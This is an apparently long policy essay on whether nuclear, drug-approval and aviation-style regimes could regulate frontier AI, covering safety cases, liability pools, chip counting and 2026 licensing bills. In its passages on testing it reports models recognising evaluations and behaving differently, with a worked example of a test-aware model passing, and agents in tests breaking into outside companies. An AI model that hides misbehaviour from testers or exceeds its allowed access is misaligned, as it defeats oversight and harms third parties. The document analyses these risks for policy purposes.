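During the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979, a relief valve stuck open, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. A similar valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio 18 months earlier. The operators there had recovered, but the warning never reached the control room at Three Mile Island.

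The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations later that year to spread such lessons. About every two years, the institute sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other plants. The team watches people work and grades the plant. The grades are confidential, but the companies' chief executives learn how their peers did, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. After the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty, the institute sent the company's board a scathing account of its management, and the two top executives soon left.

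The institute also runs the non-public database behind the fault-tree figures above. Idaho National Laboratory relies on it to estimate failure rates.

AI companies could set up something similar, and they share one of the utilities' reasons for doing so, which is that Congress might restrict them all after a disaster at one company. But most utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies, so they lost little by helping each other. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and might not want a competitor's engineers watching their research. The nuclear institute also had the backing of a federal regulator that could close a plant.

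### What a safety case can supply

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain requires one from nuclear operators. It began requiring them from offshore oil companies after the 1988 Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people. The company has to make the argument, and the regulator looks for flaws in it.

In a 2024 paper on safety cases for AI, Joshua Clymer and three colleagues describe four arguments a developer could make: that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that the model is trustworthy even though it could do great harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first argument gets weaker as models improve. It also depends on the testers, who may fail to make a model do something dangerous only because they did not try hard enough.

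Testing can establish a failure rate for some kinds of behavior, but only up to a point. If a model misbehaves in none of 3,000 representative tests, a statistician can be 95 percent confident that it does so less than about once in 1,000 uses. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure. Even then, a service that handled a billion requests a day could have up to 1,000 failures daily.

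The tests also have to resemble real use. Nuclear analysts worried about this with generators, because most of their data came from scheduled tests. *Enhanced Component Performance Study* (Ma, 2023) compared estimates from those tests with how the generators performed when plants needed them unexpectedly, and found the two consistent. But unlike generators, AI models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may behave differently as a result.

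A safety case can still specify which computers a model may reach, who or what monitors it, which test results support each claim, and what discovery would make the company withdraw it. Inspectors could check all of these, and could use ordinary risk assessment for equipment such as shutdown switches. But a developer cannot yet give a credible figure for the total chance of a catastrophe.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work that recommends "affirmative safety", a popular proposal that would require developers to show that certain risks are below a limit set in advance. Regulators can set such a limit for reactors because they can estimate the risk. Without a comparable way to estimate AI risk, a numerical limit would reward whichever company made the most convenient assumptions.

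Even a long safety case can be worthless. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case had missed the danger because the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork.

### Capped liability

In the 1950s private insurers would offer a nuclear plant only $60 million of cover, far less than a major accident might cost. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped liability at the total.

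Over time, the industry replaced most of the government's share. Each large reactor now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all such reactors must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The companies' liability is capped at that total, and Congress has promised to consider what else to do if the money runs out. In a serious accident, victims do not have to prove that the operator was careless. In 2024 Congress extended the arrangement to 2065.

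Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million. The owner of the Fukushima plant has paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, several times what the American scheme could provide. Critics call the liability cap a subsidy because the public or the victims bear the cost of the worst accidents.

In a 2024 paper included in Hatz's review, Cristian Trout proposes a similar scheme for AI. Developers of frontier models would be liable for catastrophic incidents up to a limit, even if they had not been careless, and would have to buy insurance. He expects insurers to monitor developers and press them to be safer. The law professor Gabriel Weil prefers punitive damages when a company did limited harm but risked far more, so that it pays for some of the risk before a catastrophe happens.

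The shared pool is the most attractive part to copy because it gives each company a financial interest in the others' safety. But the United States has more than 90 reactors and only five leading AI developers, so each would have to contribute more than $3 billion to match the nuclear fund. Trout would also make the developer solely responsible. Sole responsibility is simple for a power plant, which has one operator, but in AI it could shield a customer who removed a model's safeguards or gave an agent reckless instructions from liability. Congress would do better to require insurance and a pool without capping a careless company's liability.

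### Did regulation make nuclear power too expensive?

Opponents of an AI agency can point to nuclear power. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million developing its design and preparing the application, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took about three and a half years to review. Coal kills hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, mainly through air pollution, so if safety rules led utilities to burn more coal, the rules probably caused more deaths. Slow approval of a useful AI model could do similar harm to people the model would have helped, and that harm would go unnoticed.

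Regulation explains only part of the cost of nuclear plants. A 2020 study led by researchers at MIT found that much of the increase in the cost of building American plants came from engineering, supervision and falling productivity on site, though changing safety rules can contribute to all three. Vogtle's builders began with an incomplete design and had to redo faulty work. NuScale's first project, for a group of western utilities, collapsed in 2023 because the expected price of its electricity had risen, even though the commission had approved the design. South Korea also licenses reactors, but has built them much more cheaply by repeating standard designs.

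The United States is now trying to speed up reactor licensing. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to license reactors efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to rewrite most of its rules. He dismissed one of its commissioners the following month, which increased critics' fears that political pressure would weaken safety reviews. Congress had also asked for a licensing route that could accommodate new types of reactor, and by May 2026 federal regulations included a third route, Part 53, according to a copy of the code on CustomsMobile.

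It is too early to judge whether these changes will produce cheaper plants or more accidents. For AI, the length of a review matters more than its price, because a frontier model would be obsolete after a wait that is tolerable for a reactor design.

### Counting bomb material

The International Atomic Energy Agency has a different task. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the agency check their nuclear material. The agency does this partly by bookkeeping. Each country reports how much material is in each part of a plant, and inspectors calculate:

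*unaccounted material = starting stock + arrivals − departures − final stock*

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 40 and ships 30, it should have 110 left. If inspectors measure 109, they have to decide whether the missing kilogram is a measurement error or a theft. They weigh containers, measure radiation and take samples. Between visits, they use seals and cameras to monitor the material.

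The agency also needs to know how much missing material would matter. Its threshold is a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for waste. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Some experts think these figures are too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

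Even for plutonium, counting has limits. If a large plant extracts 8,000 kilograms a year from used fuel and its measurements have an error of 1 percent, its count could be off by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Counting also misses material at sites that a government has not declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a secret weapons program, and the agency sought wider powers to look for undeclared activity.

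### Why model weights are harder to count

A model with a trillion parameters (the learned numbers that make up its weights), stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. That fits on a drive small enough to carry in a pocket, and takes about 27 minutes to send over a connection that carries 10 billion bits a second. Storing each number less precisely can shrink the file to half a terabyte, usually with some loss of quality.

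Unlike stealing plutonium, copying a model leaves the owner with everything it had before, so the agency's formula for unaccounted material would give zero. Even if a government recovered the stolen copy, it could not be confident that the thief had made no others.

The file's size makes it somewhat easier to protect. If a company let only a million bytes a second leave the computers that store the weights, stealing the full file would take 23 days. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it had begun limiting outgoing data in this way. Such limits protect a secret model from theft, but they don't matter once a company publishes the weights. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply retrain a published model to remove its safeguards.

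### Counting chips instead

Supporters of the comparison reply that regulators should count chips rather than weights. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips or more, in data centers that need as much electricity as a city. Klyman and Piliero think the analogy is otherwise misleading, but they accept that both technologies need scarce physical inputs. They estimate that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of AI computing. According to other work in Hatz's review, inspectors could check compliance with an AI treaty about as well as they check compliance with nuclear arms agreements, if governments focused on hardware and developed the methods early.

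Controlling chips is the best answer to the problem of copying, but chips are a poorer target than plutonium. They are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and they have many harmless uses. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training it. The trillion-parameter file would fit in the memory of about 25 Nvidia H100 chips, so controls on large data centers would do little to stop a thief from running it, though 25 chips could not serve many users.

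The amount of computing that matters also changes. Nuclear inspectors have used 8 kilograms of plutonium as their standard for decades, because the physics of a bomb stays the same. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods were halving the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 80,000 chips to train would need only 10,000 two years later. An agency that counted chips would have to keep lowering its threshold and eventually inspect many ordinary data centers.

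### What the critics say

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Klyman and Piliero argue that the boundary between peaceful and military use is clear for nuclear power but not for AI. A country can run power reactors without making bomb-grade uranium or extracting plutonium, but the same AI model could help one person develop a medicine and another make a nerve agent. They also note that private companies dominate AI, producing 51 notable models in 2023 while governments produced two.

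Röhrlich, who wrote a history of the atomic agency, replies that governments had to negotiate the nuclear boundary, and that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved disputes about where it lay. The record supports her. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and France has long extracted plutonium to make reactor fuel. Governments could negotiate limits for AI too, but Klyman and Piliero are right that it would be harder, because nuclear inspectors can at least measure how enriched a sample of uranium is.

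Klyman and Piliero would restrict behavior instead, for example through a joint promise by the United States and China to limit the use of AI in influence operations. They cite a 2015 agreement between the two countries not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. But American officials later accused China of breaking it, which suggests that such promises also need a way to check compliance. They also suggest that countries could warn each other before large training runs, which would be easier to verify because data centers can be watched.

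Vermeer's RAND study helps to explain why the debate is so confusing. He rates his four technologies on the traits that affect how well governments can control them:

| Trait | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious safety or security risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard for newcomers to compete | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
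| Physical assets to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The entries for genetic engineering describe the 1970s. Frontier AI fits the nuclear column while a company is training a model, because training requires a huge number of chips. Once anyone can download the model's weights, it looks much more like encryption. Vermeer thinks an atomic agency for AI could work if the technology stays expensive, depends on assets that governments can monitor, and poses dangers that rivals agree on. If people could build dangerous models on ordinary computers, he would rely more on shared norms and on partnerships between government and researchers.

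### What the research finds useful

Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that drew lessons for AI from nuclear history, and selected 43 studies. They cover early attempts to control the technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety rules.

The studies of domestic safety are the most optimistic about the comparison. They recommend practices that reactor regulators already follow, such as monitoring a system throughout its life and deciding in advance which events companies must report. Most of the studies that discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency are much more critical. They stress that the agency has had trouble enforcing its rules, that software is harder to monitor than uranium, and that no event like Hiroshima has convinced governments of the danger of AI.

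Hatz concludes that the analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it provides ideas about deterrence, shows which policies failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is reasonable, but it makes the analogy almost impossible to fault, since a nuclear policy that would fail for AI also counts as a useful lesson. Hatz's selection of studies also favors the analogy, because it leaves out work that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth. The review is a good guide to what researchers have learned from nuclear history, but not to how many find the comparison convincing.

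Some of the most useful lessons come from failures. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, despite its intense security. In one study Hatz covers, the author concludes from this that AI developers should not postpone safety research in the hope that secrecy will give them a long lead at the end. Other studies examine the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international body control uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead. A treaty to limit AI chips could fail for the same reason. The United States has restricted China's access to the best chips since 2022, so China would probably see an agreement that froze each country's current share as another attempt to preserve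 an American lead.

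## Could frontier models be approved like new drugs?

Reactor regulators can estimate the chance of an accident because engineers know how pumps and generators fail. Drug regulators often have to decide without knowing how a drug works. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but nobody worked out how it relieves pain until the early 1970s. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead requires companies to test each new drug on volunteers under controlled conditions and record the results. Nobody fully understands how a frontier model produces its answers either, so drug trials look like a better pattern for AI than reactor risk estimates. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists several people and groups who have proposed copying the FDA, including Gary Marcus.

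### How the FDA got its veto

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let federal officials inspect medicines and take bad ones off the market, but it didn't let them stop a company from putting a new drug on sale. Vaccines were an exception because a 1902 law had already created something like a license for them.

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a proposal for licensing AI, retells the accident that ended this arrangement for other drugs. In the summer of 1937, a chemist at the S.E. Massengill Company made a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat. The company checked its flavor, appearance and smell, then shipped 633 crates. A month later, after doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths, an American Medical Association laboratory became the first to test the liquid for toxicity. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. The FDA sent out nearly all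 of its inspectors and chemists to collect the remaining 234 gallons, but more than 100 people died. No law required safety tests, so officials had to seize the drug on the grounds that its name, "elixir", falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The FDA had 60 days to object, and if it did nothing, the company could sell the drug. Companies did not have to show that the drug worked.

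In 1960 the Richardson-Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence, which restarted the 60-day review period each time. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and it eventually harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. Salvador puts the number of American children harmed at 17. Kelsey's refusal kept thalidomide off the American market, but the 1938 act barely controlled experiments, and the company had already handed more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors to try on their patients.

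Congress responded with the Kefauver–Harris amendments of 1962. They required companies to prove that a drug worked, gave the FDA 180 days to decide whether to approve it, and greatly tightened control over experiments on patients.

### What a drug goes through today

A company first studies a drug in the laboratory and in animals. It then tells the FDA how it plans to test the drug on people, and waits 30 days in case the agency objects. Three phases of human trials follow. The success rates below come from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, which tracked drugs in development from 2011 to 2020.

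| Stage | Usual number of people | Main question | Share that go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 20 to 100 | What dose can people tolerate? | 52% |
| Phase II | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work on patients? | 29% |
| Phase III | 300 to 3,000 | Do the benefits hold up, and what are the side effects? | 58% |
| FDA review | None | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 91% |

Multiplied together, these shares mean about 8 percent of drugs that enter human trials reach the market. The successful ones take ten and a half years on average. Researchers at Tufts University estimated in 2016 that each approved drug costs $2.6 billion to develop, including failed drugs and the return investors could have earned elsewhere. A 2020 study in *JAMA*, which used companies' public accounts, put the median at about $1 billion.

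The FDA's review takes up little of that time. The agency aims to decide within ten months of accepting a standard application, or six for an important new treatment, and in 2025 it began a program that promises some companies an answer in one or two months. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the system's main cost is the experiments. The FDA approves about nine in ten of the applications it receives, since companies drop most weak drugs long before they apply, partly because they expect the agency would reject them.

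The FDA and the company agree on a label that states what the drug treats, the dose and the warnings. After approval, doctors and patients report side effects, and the agency can order further studies, change the warnings or take the drug off the market. This stage is the weakest part of the system. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had completed only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies five years later.

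### Two arguments from 2024

Carpenter, the historian of the Post Office, has also written a history of the FDA. In their paper on AI, he and Ezell define approval regulation more narrowly than most people who use the term. Under their definition, the regulator makes a company run tests and uses the results to decide whether the company may continue. Drug companies follow the FDA's rules for trials because they need its permission, and those trials give the FDA the evidence to decide. They also earn the most from their newest products, so they want to stay on good terms with the officials who will review the next one. AI companies would have at least as strong a reason to comply, since each new model displaces the last within months.

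Carpenter and Ezell say one reason this is possible for medicines is that the FDA can identify the product, which is a molecule, and its makers. It can also see that trials are taking place. Selling an unapproved drug at scale is hard to hide, partly because insurers will not pay for it. The harms are also mostly familiar. Doctors know which blood tests reveal liver damage and how it usually progresses.

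Frontier AI met few of these conditions in 2024. Carpenter and Ezell thought the greatest obstacles were the difficulty of enforcing testing rules and the lack of established signs of catastrophic risk. The main test for AI was red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into bad behavior. Carpenter and Ezell compared it to the stress tests that banking regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. They did not think the obstacles were permanent, since drug regulation took most of a century to develop and officials might learn from lighter rules first. But they conceded that the worst AI disasters might leave no chance to learn.

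Salvador was more optimistic, and set out a procedure based mainly on the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft:

1. Before training a model that will use more than a set amount of computing, the company applies for permission. It describes the model, predicts how its abilities will develop, and shows that its safety and security measures are in place.
2. While the company trains the model under supervision, the regulator lists what the model must satisfy before release. The company plans an experiment for each item.
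3. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document that sets the conditions of release and the precautions the company must keep up afterward.

The second step is the hardest. Salvador acknowledged that nobody had a complete list of requirements or reliable experiments to test them, and that a company might skip the process by using a model internally.

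Carpenter and Ezell hoped to learn from lighter federal rules, including the reporting duties in a 2023 executive order, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. States have since done most of the experimenting with regulation. The amount of computing used in training has also become a poorer guide to what a model can do, because developers now get large gains by having models reason at length before they answer. But a few companies still build the most advanced models, and Carpenter and Ezell expected that concentration to make approval easier.

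The politics have changed most. In the fall of 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring government testing of the most powerful models before they reach the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A year later, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

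### What officials would be approving

The FDA approves a drug for a particular condition, but doctors may prescribe it for others, and about a fifth of American prescriptions are for such unapproved uses. A trained professional still decides whether each patient should have the drug, whereas anyone with an account can ask a chatbot for anything.

The FDA also uses a drug's stated use to decide how much danger to accept. A cancer drug can have severe side effects and still be worth taking, because the patient gets the benefit as well as the risk. For a frontier model, regulators would have to weigh thousands of benefits, and the people most at risk from a rogue agent may never have used the model.

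A drug's composition is fixed, and Carpenter and Ezell note that the FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same thing. Developers change their models after release, and customers retrain them or connect them to new tools, so a report about one version may not apply to another. According to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would require developers to publish a new risk report when they release a "substantially modified" model. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The Frontier Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the regulator would have to decide what counts as substantial.

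The FDA already has a way to regulate medical software that changes after approval. Since 2022, device makers have been able to get a plan for future changes approved in advance. The plan specifies what they may alter and which tests each new version must pass. An AI regulator could do the same, and require a fresh review only when a developer trained a much larger model or gave an existing one a new ability, such as using the internet unsupervised. This would cover the developer's own changes, but not those that other people make to a model whose weights anyone can download.

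### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose a model does something dangerous in a fraction *p* of its tasks. If *n* tests are independent of each other, the chance that all of them come out clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95 percent limit is the failure rate at which a clean record would still happen 5 percent of the time:

*(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n*

To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, a company needs about 30,000 tests (3 × 10,000) without a failure. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the model fails once, the company needs about 47,000 tests in total.

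Drug trials have the same limit. About 2,500 people took the diabetes drug Rezulin in trials before its approval in 1997, and none of them had liver failure. That result could rule out only a liver failure rate above about 1 in 830. Dozens of patients later died of liver failure, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2000.

A drug company would struggle to recruit 30,000 volunteers, while an AI company can run 30,000 tests in about a day. Models would be easier to approve than medicines if the number of tests were the only difficulty.

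The tests also have to be independent. If a company writes 300 scenarios and runs each one 100 times, it gets 30,000 results but has tested only 300 situations. If a model's failures depend mostly on the situation, the limit for new situations is closer to 3/300, or 1 in 100.

A company could also keep trying until it passed. A model that fails an average of once in 10,000 tasks has a 5 percent chance of completing 30,000 tests without a failure. If the company adjusted the model slightly after each failed attempt and tried up to 14 times in all, it would have a better-than-even chance of passing at least once. The FDA requires companies to notify it before they test a drug on people, which makes failed trials hard to hide. An AI regulator would need a record of every test, including failed ones.

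Even extensive testing doesn't help if a model behaves differently in real use. A liver reacts to a drug the same way whether or not anyone is running a trial, but AI models can sometimes recognize a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from ordinary use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Models have improved a great deal since then.

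A model might do something dangerous in 1 of every 1,000 real tasks but never when it recognizes a test, and it might recognize 99 percent of tests. If a company ran 30,000 tests, only the 300 or so that the model didn't recognize would show how it behaves in real use. The model would have a 74 percent chance of passing every test, and the company would then report a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 when the true rate was 1 in 1,000. Running millions of tests would probably expose this model, because it would fail to recognize some of them, but would not expose a model that recognized every test.

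The opposite confusion is possible too. In Anthropic's incidents, models that had been told they were in a simulation broke into real companies.

An average failure rate is also the wrong measure for deliberate misuse. If a safeguard fails once in 10,000 attempts, an ordinary user may never notice, but a hacker with a program that keeps rewording a request could get past it within hours.

Some questions about AI suit a drug-style trial. In 2025 Anthropic asked two small groups to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 model. The second group's plans scored about two and a half times as high. Like a drug trial, the experiment compared people with and without the product, and it didn't require anyone to understand how the model worked. This kind of trial can measure a danger that somebody has already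 thought of, but it is much less useful for finding out what an agent will do on its own.

### Harm before anyone applies

The FDA now controls experiments as well as sales because Richardson-Merrell gave thalidomide tablets to doctors. Trials can still go badly wrong. In London in 2006, six healthy volunteers suffered organ failure within hours of receiving an experimental antibody. But they had agreed to take part, and nobody outside the trial was in danger.

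During a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part. Carpenter and Ezell add that an abandoned drug can sit harmlessly on a shelf, but someone could steal and use an unreleased model's weights.

Reviewing only releases might even make this problem worse. If approval took six months, a company would spend those months using the model in its own research and perhaps training the next one. The public would get older models, and the most capable systems would stay inside companies for longer, where few outsiders could study them.

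This is the strongest reason to start the review before training, as Salvador suggested. Dario Amodei now supports a version of the idea. In an outline published on November 30, 2026, he called for risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and for government power to block unsafe ones, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. He also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. That delay would affect AI research inside the company, where the FDA model is least useful.

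### The cost of waiting

Economists have argued about the drawbacks of drug approval since the 1970s. Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without making them noticeably better. The pharmacologist William Wardell found that many drugs reached patients in Britain years before patients in the United States, a delay that became known as the drug lag. He later estimated that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain, could have saved 10,000 American lives a year.

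Practolol also shows why the argument is hard to settle. Its maker stopped general sales in the mid-1970s because the drug was damaging patients' eyes and abdomens, but safer drugs of the same type turned out to save lives. Peltzman's critics replied that the flow of new drugs had started to fall before 1962 and fell in other countries as well. Some of the missing drugs were also no loss, since an FDA review of about 3,400 products that had gone on sale between 1938 and 1962 found that more than 1,000 did not work as claimed.

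The lag shrank after 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. From 2001 to 2010, its median review took 322 days, compared with 366 at the European agency. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved at least 140,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 had been lost through drugs that later proved unsafe. But Carpenter and others found that year that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data.

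For AI, this research supports paying for enough reviewers and being wary of tight deadlines. Delay also has a downside, since a model that helps doctors or finds security flaws could do a lot of good in six months. The risk of moving too fast depends on how the company releases the model. The company can withdraw a model that customers reach through its own servers, as a drug maker can withdraw a drug, but it cannot recall weights it has published.

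Approval also favors large companies. The FDA charged about $4.7 million to review a new drug application in fiscal 2026, although a small company can request a waiver for its first application. Clinical trials cost far more, which leads many small companies to sell their drugs to large ones or work with them. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in an industry with few companies. If so, breaking up the largest AI developers could make approval work less well.

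Frontier developers could easily afford the tests. Salvador reported in 2024 that the most capable models already cost more than $100 million to train. The burden would be heavier for a small company that retrains someone else's model for hospitals or law firms, especially if each version needed its own approval. Congress could reduce that burden by licensing only the original developers and setting simpler rules for everyone else, but then nobody would review a small company's changes, even if they made a safe model dangerous.

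### Senator Schiff's licensing bill

The MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, on December 3, 2026, comes closer to drug approval than the two rival bills in Congress. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee evaluations of advanced models, and a developer would need its approval before releasing one. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as a full licensing system. Schiff had argued in October that there was "just too much profit motive" for AI companies to police themselves, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

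They see the bill as putting the Trump administration's current approach into law. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, similarly calls the administration's summer 2026 limits on models a de facto licensing system.

The MONITOR Act differs from the FDA's method in who does the testing. Drug companies run their own trials under FDA rules, and agency staff examine the data. The act's regulator would rely on independent verification organizations, licensed private bodies that audit AI developers. That could give officials better evidence than developers' own tests, as long as the auditors are competent and don't depend too heavily on the developers' goodwill.

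The larger weakness is when approval applies. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act requires permission to release a model, while the SAFE AI Act would also have government evaluators test models before internal use. A license tied to release would have done nothing about the Hugging Face breach. Schiff is aware of this problem. In his September essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, he called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions.

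Approval does not have to replace lawsuits. In 2009 the Supreme Court let a musician who had lost her arm after an injection sue the drug's maker under state law, even though the FDA had approved the drug's label. Congress should specify whether people injured by a licensed AI model would have the same right.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in January, but President Trump has resisted measures that might hold the AI industry back, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A licensing law would need his signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

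### Would the courts allow it?

The First Amendment does little to limit the FDA's power to keep a pill off the market, because a pill is not speech. But chatbots answer in words, so opponents can argue that requiring a license for AI amounts to requiring a license to speak.

Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper from the think tank TechFreedom, makes that case in two parts. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the Post Office hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the recipient sent in a card asking for it. If Americans have a right to receive that propaganda, Barthold reasons, they also have a right to receive a chatbot's answers. He then compares an AI company's choices about training data and safeguards to a newspaper's decisions about what to print. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida was not persuaded by the chatbot company Character.AI's argument that its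 chatbot's words were protected speech, and she let a mother's lawsuit against the company over her son's suicide proceed. The case later settled.

Barthold mostly attacks rules about what chatbots may say, such as bans on giving professional advice. A license that depended on whether an AI agent could break into a bank's computers would be easier to defend, because breaking in is not speech. But many safety tests check whether a model gives out dangerous information, such as how nerve agents work. Refusing a license on those grounds would be harder to defend, because the objection is to the information itself.

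*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. It draws on the case of Daniel Bernstein, who needed a government license in the 1990s to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999, a federal appeals court ruled that the program's source code, which people can read, was speech. The court did not extend this ruling to object code, the version that only a computer uses, and model weights look more like object code. The ruling is not binding precedent, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before a final decision.

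Even if models count as speech, Mark and Scher expect licensing to survive. Courts are most hostile to prior restraints, which block speech in advance instead of punishing it afterward. But they sometimes accept a permit system with strong safeguards. In a 1965 case about Maryland's film censors, the Supreme Court said that the censor must decide quickly and prove the film is unprotected, and that a court must be able to review the decision promptly.

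That last requirement is hard to combine with the FDA's method. A drug company has to prove that its product is safe, and it has to wait if the evidence is unclear. If courts treated a model as a film, the government would have to prove that it was dangerous, and unclear evidence would favor release. Anthropic's draft bill would make the government persuade a judge before blocking a model, so it would fit the 1965 ruling better than the MONITOR Act would. But it would also give up the company's burden of proof, which is what makes drug approval so powerful.

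An agency could not avoid these questions by stretching an old law to cover AI. In 1996 the FDA tried to regulate cigarettes using its authority over drugs and medical devices. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not given the agency that power, and Congress did not do so until 2009. Mark and Scher expect courts to demand a clear new statute for AI as well. They regard slow rulemaking as a bigger obstacle to licensing than the First Amendment. A revised version of their paper, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, adds that the law must define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, because the government would then owe the developer a fair procedure before taking that interest away.

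Milder rules could also be challenged in court. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn that even laws that only require companies to disclose information about their models may violate the First Amendment. They describe California as an early test case.

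## Can testing be delegated, as in aviation and finance?

Drug companies run their own trials, but the FDA's staff decide whether the results are good enough. Some regulators delegate more of this work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers approve parts of a design on its behalf, and the industry-funded body FINRA writes and enforces many of the rules for American stockbrokers. In the summer of 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind each chose one of these arrangements as a model for regulating AI.

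### What the companies asked for

In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares today's models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if designed or run badly. He wants outsiders to test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could do the testing itself or authorize private organizations to do it. The government could then block or reverse a release. Amodei thinks stricter rules may become necessary if the most powerful systems come to resemble nuclear material, but does not want to write those rules yet.

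The plan his company published alongside the essay is looser than the FAA comparison suggests. An airline may not fly passengers in a new type of airplane until the FAA has certified it. Under Anthropic (2026), a developer could release a model unless the agency found one of a few listed faults, such as a missing evaluation, an unqualified evaluator, or an evaluator's finding that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The plan offers lawmakers several ways to stop a model, one of which would require the agency to sue.

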